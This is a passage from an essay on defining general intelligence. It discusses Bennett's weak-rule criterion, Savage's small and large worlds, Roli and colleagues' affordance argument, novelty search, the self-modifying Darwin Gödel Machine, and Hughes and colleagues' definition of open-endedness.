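The proof's way of counting is questionable. It counts a hypothesis as solving every task whose correct outputs are all among those the hypothesis permits, so a more permissive hypothesis is counted as solving more tasks. But by Bennett's own definition, a hypothesis solves a task only if it permits all the correct outputs in the given situations and no incorrect ones. In a single situation with two possible outputs, 0 and 1, either, both or neither may be correct, which makes four cases. A hypothesis that permits both outputs is right in one case, and so is a hypothesis that permits only 0. If the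 four cases are equally likely, weakness brings no advantage, much as the no-free-lunch theorems suggest. The advantage in the experiment would then come from the regularity of arithmetic, which a uniform distribution over tasks does not assume.

The theory also still depends partly on a language, because the weakness of a rule depends on the vocabulary, just as program length depends on the reference machine. Bennett replies that the vocabulary describes a physical body, so it is a fact about the system and not an arbitrary choice. This reply is good if someone can say which facts a given body registers. But a robot's designer could list them at the level of pixels, voltages or objects, and each list would give different counts.

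Unlike the shortest program, the weakest rule is computable if the vocabulary is finite. Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, concedes that the search may still be intractable, because the number of possible statements can double with each fact added to the vocabulary and can reach about 10³⁰ with 100 facts.

Of the three definitions, Bennett's is the closest to optimisation. The learner selects the weakest rule, and for his upper bound on intelligence, Bennett also selects the vocabulary that leaves the most room for weak rules. In the 2022 paper, he derives the preference for weak rules from expected reward. He argues that it maximises a learner's expected total reward if the learner receives 1 at every step from the moment it finds a correct rule. Bennett replaces AIXI's prior and its interface between agent and world, but his definition still relies on maximisation.

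### Prediction, benefit and reach

Chen criticises all six definitions in the 2026 survey: test scores, problem solving, reward, prediction, adaptation and learning efficiency. Chen objects that the reward definition favours greedy agents, like a child who eats one marshmallow now and forgoes two later. This is true only of agents with a short horizon.

In the survey, Chen prefers to start from prediction but finds it insufficient, because two people may both foresee rain and only one of them take an umbrella. Chen therefore proposes that intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. AIXI's formula has the same two parts. Chen wants a definition that can be used to compare people with machines, which AIXI was never meant to do, but someone must decide what counts as a benefit.

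Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, uses separate measures for skill and learning. The first, adaptive reach, is the average probability that a system succeeds across a range of environments. The second is how much useful information the system acquires per unit of energy it dissipates. A trained system that has stopped learning scores zero on the second measure but may still score highly on the first, which removes the difficulty with Wang's perfect scorer.

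In a small worked example, one agent learns the rule that determines the right action, while another memorises the right action for every observation, including irrelevant detail. Both are always right in training. Across 1,000 environments with varying amounts of irrelevant detail, the first has an adaptive reach of 1.00 and the second 0.54. How efficiently an agent learns and how broadly it succeeds are therefore separate questions. Adaptive reach is in effect the Legg–Hutter average without the universal prior, and Djordjevic accepts that its users must choose the environments and what counts as success in them.

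## Can there be intelligence without a fixed goal and a fixed set of possibilities?

The rival definitions in the previous section measure learners differently, but they still start from tasks that somebody has set. An optimisation problem needs a set of options and a quantity that ranks them, and a more radical objection is that part of intelligence may lie in producing both. The courier with ten parcels solves her problem when she finds the shortest route. If she instead persuades her customers to collect their parcels from her garage, she has found an option that was not among the 3,628,800 possible delivery orders. If she decides to bake bread instead, she has changed the quantity that ranks her options. AIXI never has to choose what to pursue, and some critics doubt that any program could find an option outside the set it started with.

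### Small and large worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage had a similar worry about his own theory, a set of axioms for rational choice under uncertainty that he proposed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In a passage quoted in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), he summed up his approach in the proverb "Look before you leap" and the opposite approach in "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Binmore's *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007) uses the proverbs to explain Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. A world is small if one can always look before leaping, and large if it contains some bridges that one cannot cross in advance. Savage thought his theory valid only in small worlds. According to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), he called applying it anywhere else "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous".

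Deciding whether to take an umbrella is a small-world problem. There are two actions and two kinds of weather, so a table with four boxes can hold everything that matters. Someone deciding whether to emigrate cannot make such a table, because she cannot name the friends she will make or the jobs she will be offered, some of them in trades that do not exist yet.

A world can be large because it has too many possibilities to work through, as chess does for a person, or because some of its possibilities have not occurred to anyone. The big world hypothesis, that every agent is smaller than its world, is mainly about the first kind of largeness. That kind is not a problem for AIXI, which has unlimited computing power and whose formula settles a response to every possible series of percepts before the first action. The second kind could still be a problem, because AIXI's list of possibilities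 may be incomplete.

Probability theory can partly account for unforeseen possibilities. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) examines learning procedures that allow for new concepts. For example, a naturalist who has caught n butterflies may not know how many species there are. One simple rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 1) that the next butterfly will belong to a species she has not seen, so after 99 butterflies the probability is 0.01. She can use this rule without a list of species, but she cannot use it to predict what the new species will look like or whether it will matter to her.

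### Finding the problem

*Open Ended Intelligence*, the essay by Weinbaum and Veitas, objects to a given environment and a given goal, as the first section described. It argues that general intelligence starts with identifying the problems to be solved, so Weinbaum and Veitas ask what it means to become intelligent. Following the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, they hold that the agent, its goals and the objects around it all take shape gradually together. They call this process open-ended intelligence and compare it to a baby learning to talk, who is already learning before it can say anything clearly.

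Weinbaum and Veitas consider it absurd to rescue the usual framework with a universal goal, one that would cover all goals as the universal prior covers all computable environments. They argue that any course of action that served some of these goals would harm others. If the goals of having a door open at noon and having it shut count equally, opening it is exactly as good as shutting it. An agent must therefore favour some goals before it can act intelligently.

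The argument works for goals that conflict directly, though some actions serve both goals. For example, holding the key helps an agent whether it will need to open the door or lock it. Legg and Hutter avoid the absurdity differently. Their measure covers many goals, but the agent can learn from the rewards in each environment which goal it faces. Neither reply explains how an agent could come to have goals of its own, which is what Weinbaum and Veitas wanted to know. Their own answer is hard to test. They concede that one can never speak clearly of their concept, and they offer no way to tell which of two systems has more of it.

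### Uses that nobody listed

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, make a more definite claim: no program that a Turing machine could run will ever have general intelligence. Their argument relies on affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what its surroundings offer an animal, for good or ill. A step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry. Their main example is an engine block. Its makers meant it to drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. The argument runs as follows:

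1. General intelligence requires finding new uses for things, as when somebody stops a leak in the ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use does not follow logically from another.
3. A program works by deduction from a given set of objects, properties and relations, so whatever it finds was already implicit in that set.
4. Therefore no program can find a truly new use, and none can have general intelligence.

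They add that organisms do find new uses, and conclude that organisms are not Turing machines. In their view, organisms differ because they constantly maintain and repair themselves, which gives them needs and therefore goals, while nothing matters to an algorithm.

Roli and colleagues compare a program's possibilities to Lego bricks, which fit together in an enormous number of ways, but only where their makers intended. A child with a knife and some sticky tape can make parts that nobody could have listed in advance. They argue that Bayesian learning doesn't remove this limit, because a program that revises its beliefs about which engine blocks make good paperweights will never discover that an engine block can also crack coconuts.

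That is true of the paperweight program, but a program may still be able to reach a use that nobody can list. Nobody can list all the good plans in chess, and none are written in the rules, yet chess programs find plans that surprise grandmasters. Roli and colleagues answer that such surprises are deductions too long for people to follow. They also grant that a program could deduce the coconut use from the premises that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable, but they do not count this as a discovery because the premises already contained the answer. By that standard, a castaway who reasoned from the same premises would have discovered nothing either. The conclusion therefore depends more on what counts as new than on what programs cannot do.

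The claim about organisms also needs more support. Crows and chimpanzees improvise tools to solve problems, but this doesn't show that their improvising is beyond computation. Leike holds that current physical theories are computable. If the physics of an animal's body is computable too, a program could in principle imitate whatever the animal does. Roli and colleagues take seriously the objection that we might never be able to tell a sophisticated program from a true agent by observation, and that their argument might then have no practical importance. They reply mainly that their account of organisms explains more.

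*Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* also starts from people's ability to see what an object is good for without having used it that way, but takes the opposite view, that such insights must be computable from the structure of memory. It proposes a robot that would represent objects by the actions and percepts it has experienced with them.

### New uses as new predictions

A defender of AIXI can answer without settling what counts as new, because AIXI has a list of programs that predict percepts rather than a list of uses. A new use is then a series of actions that leads to a rewarding percept in a way nobody had considered. Suppose a robot can perform ten different actions, and cracking the coconut on the engine block takes a particular series of twenty. AIXI's formula evaluates all 10²⁰ series of that length, including this one, and needs no label such as "hammer" for any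 of them. If the robot has often seen hard things break brittle ones, programs that simulate solid bodies may have most of the weight, and they predict that the coconut will open. The knife and tape present no special difficulty, because a program can simulate both a brick and the plastic it is made of.

Under this reply, the sets of actions and percepts are still fixed, but this is less restrictive than it sounds, because instruments can turn unfamiliar things into familiar signals, as a Geiger counter turns radiation into clicks.

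The given reward is a more serious concession. An agent rewarded only for opening coconuts may learn that wine bottles fit into the cylinders of the engine block, but it has no reason to put them there unless doing so helps it open coconuts. A person might start collecting wine because she notices that she has somewhere to keep it. Roli and colleagues describe goals, actions and affordances as constantly producing one another in this way. AIXI's formula contains no step from a new possibility to a new final goal. A defender could say that the collector always had a deeper goal, such as pleasure, and merely found another means to it. But we can attribute a suitable goal to anything after the fact, even a rock, so this defence explains little unless we can also use the deeper goal to predict what she will take up next.

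### Knowing what matters

A real robot cannot evaluate 10²⁰ sequences of actions. By moving at random, it may discover that the block is hard, has sharp edges and slides to the left. Roli and colleagues ask how the robot could know which of these facts will help with the coconut.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that every living thing in a large world must pick out what matters before it can reason about it. They call this relevance realisation. What matters depends on the organism as well as its surroundings. Water is like syrup to a paramecium, a single-celled creature that drills its way forward, while a porpoise in the same water hardly notices its thickness and has to deal with currents and drag.

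They argue that no algorithm can completely capture this process. No one can list all the features that might matter in a situation, and the features that matter in different situations share no property that a program could use to recognise them. Treating the choice as an optimisation problem leads to a regress, because first deciding which features to search through is another optimisation problem with its own search space. Heuristics reduce the search but do not end the regress, since the agent must recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can pick a heuristic.

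The regress resembles the one about deciding how long to think, and the answer from bounded optimality works here too. Natural selection has shaped the frog's nervous system so that it snaps at small moving things without ever working out which features of a fly matter. A program could likewise respond to the right features without first searching for them. Jaeger and colleagues object that an algorithm's frame always comes from an external programmer, but much of the frog's frame also came from outside the frog.

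They describe their case as an incompleteness argument and compare it to Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich and consistent formal system leaves some truths unproved. They may be right that nobody can write a complete theory of relevance, but that would not show that organisms do something no program could do. A large neural network is a program, and nobody can fully describe what it treats as relevant either.

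AIXI does not face the problem of relevance, because it can use every detail of every percept. Relevance is a problem for limited agents, so the argument supports Wang's view that coping with limits is part of intelligence more than it supports the idea of intelligence without a fixed goal. The source that Jaeger and colleagues propose for an organism's goals also gives that idea little support. At the most basic level, they say, the right thing to do is whatever keeps the organism alive. Although no programmer assigned that goal, it is hardly more flexible than a reward.

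### Reaching a goal by ignoring it

Experiments can address the narrower question of whether a search does better when it ignores its goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) studied this with evolutionary algorithms, which create many candidate solutions, select some and make altered copies of them. Such algorithms normally select the candidates that come closest to the goal. This fails if the way to the goal first leads away from it. For example, to get out of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when one pulls, one has to push one's fingers further in.

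Suppose a robot starts five metres from the exit of a maze, but a wall is in the way and the only path first leads twenty metres in the other direction. If robots are scored by their straight-line distance to the exit, one that presses against the wall scores better than one that has set off along the path, so selection will fill the population with robots that press against the wall.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, selects candidates whose behaviour differs from what has come before. Its usual measure is

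$$\text{novelty}(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{distance}(x,\,y_i)$$

where y₁ to yₖ are the k known behaviours most similar to x. If a robot's behaviour is the place where it ends up, another robot at the wall scores almost nothing, while the first to get eight metres down the path scores about eight. The exit plays no part in the calculation.

In the maze experiments, novelty search needed significantly fewer trials than goal-directed search to find robots that reached the goal. In harder mazes, novelty search nearly always succeeded, while goal-directed search almost always failed. In another task, novelty search produced two-legged robots that walked significantly further than robots selected for walking far. Lehman and Stanley explain that there are only so many simple behaviours, so a search that keeps finding new behaviours must move on to more complex ones.

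They stress that the method does not solve every problem and that its success depends on how researchers describe behaviour. If turning the wheels in an unfamiliar rhythm counted as new behaviour, the search might never produce a robot that leaves the first corridor. The experiments show that a goal can be a poor guide for a search, but the original goal was still the measure of success for both methods.

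AIXI would not get stuck at the wall in this way, because it compares whole futures instead of rewarding each step for apparent progress. On the two-button machine, the same calculation favours button B, although B gives no reward at first. A searcher that cannot calculate so far ahead may do better with another rule. Lehman and Stanley mention one that Hutter himself published with Legg in 2006, a selection scheme that favours candidates with unusual scores over those with high ones.

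### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combined a goal with a bonus for exploring. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will increase its expected utility. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues test the changes instead.

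Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. In each of 80 rounds, the system selects an agent, and the agent rewrites its own code to remedy a weakness. The altered copy takes a programming test and joins an archive if it can still edit code. The language model itself never changes. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

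$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where α is the share of test problems it solves and n is the number of working copies already made from it. An agent that solves half the problems and has four such copies gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30 per cent but has no copies gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on parts of two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and compared it with three reduced versions.

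| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always alters the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always alters the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The version without an archive hardly improved, but it could not go back, so one bad change damaged everything that followed. The version that always builds on the best agent is a better test of exploration. It achieved about two thirds of the full system's gain on SWE-bench, and allowing weaker parents added another 10.3 percentage points. On Polyglot, exploration made a difference of four problems out of 50. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, and it averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so its score there was not due to luck.

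The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent shows why weaker parents can help. Changes in rounds 4 and 56 produced agents that scored lower than their parents, but later changes built on these agents and produced one that beat all its predecessors.

The system also bears on the argument about new uses. Its agents gave themselves a tool for editing parts of a file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a problem and has a language model choose the best. Nobody had listed these features for the system, but they were possible Python programs, and the language model had probably been trained on text about similar ones. Roli and colleagues would call them combinations of what was already there.

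The goal and the selection rule stayed fixed throughout, and the agents could not rewrite the rule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a truly open-ended process would not depend on a single objective, and suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, and calls them fully open-ended. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Changing the self-modification procedure or the measure that guides the search is different from choosing what counts as an improvement.

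### Is novelty itself a goal?

Novelty search ranks candidates by a novelty score at every step, so each selection is a small optimisation problem. But no behaviour stays at the top of the ranking, because the first robot to reach a corner of the maze scores highly and the tenth scores almost nothing.

Ranking histories by their total novelty can turn the whole search into an ordinary optimisation problem, much as knowledge-seeking agents maximise what they learn. If the novelty of each event is limited and later events count less, the total meets Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition and a best policy exists. The condition fails for the goal of producing new things forever, as it does for the goal of pressing a button infinitely often. Rewarding novelty can therefore remove the final target, but somebody still has to decide what counts as different.

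### Surprise that makes sense afterwards

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, leave that decision to an observer. The observer watches a system produce a series of artefacts, such as aircraft designs, and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in predicting artefact T after seeing the first t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

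$$\mathrm{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathrm{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that something less predictable is always to come. It is learnable if a longer history always helps, which means that

$$\mathrm{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathrm{E}[\ell(t,T)]\quad\text{whenever } t<t'<T$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable. A television that shows random noise stops being novel once the observer has learned its statistics. If somebody keeps switching it to unrelated random channels, it stays novel but is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Open-endedness also depends on the observer, since a system that produces aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could not learn from the designs and a far more knowledgeable alien might not find them new.

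These conditions are easier to meet than they look. For example, a counter could move up or down by 1 after each toss of a fair coin, while an observer measures prediction error by the square of the distance. The best prediction is the counter's present position, and the expected error for a position k tosses ahead is k. After 10 tosses, the expected error is 10 for the 20th position and 90 for the 100th, so the counter is novel. After 15 tosses, the expected error for the 20th position has fallen to 5, so the counter is also learnable. It is therefore open-ended by this definition, though few people would find it interesting for long. Hughes and colleagues say that the choice of error measure expresses what an observer finds interesting, and that the observer must fix it without knowing the system. The definition therefore still needs a quantity chosen in advance, but the observer chooses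 it and the system doesn't have to maximise it.

Their example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Its successive strategies surprised experts, who could learn from each one and still lose to the next. AlphaGo had a fixed goal and fixed rules, so under this definition a system can be open-ended even with a fixed goal and a fixed set of possibilities. Roli and colleagues mean something stronger, because they do not count a surprise as new if it comes only from the observer's limited knowledge or computing power.

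Hughes and colleagues claim that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, since it would have to keep making discoveries. They think training on ever larger collections of existing data is unlikely to produce such a system. They concede that AlphaGo's discoveries stay within Go. A broader system, AdA, learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion variants, but its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the limited size of AdA's neural network.

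Roli and colleagues see a similar levelling off in Avida, a simulation in which digital organisms reproduce and evolve, but they attribute it to the use of algorithms. Seeing a finite simulation stop producing surprises doesn't show whether algorithms or limited size is the cause. Larger worlds and networks could provide better evidence. If novelty kept levelling off at the same point as they grew, limited size would be hard to defend as the explanation.
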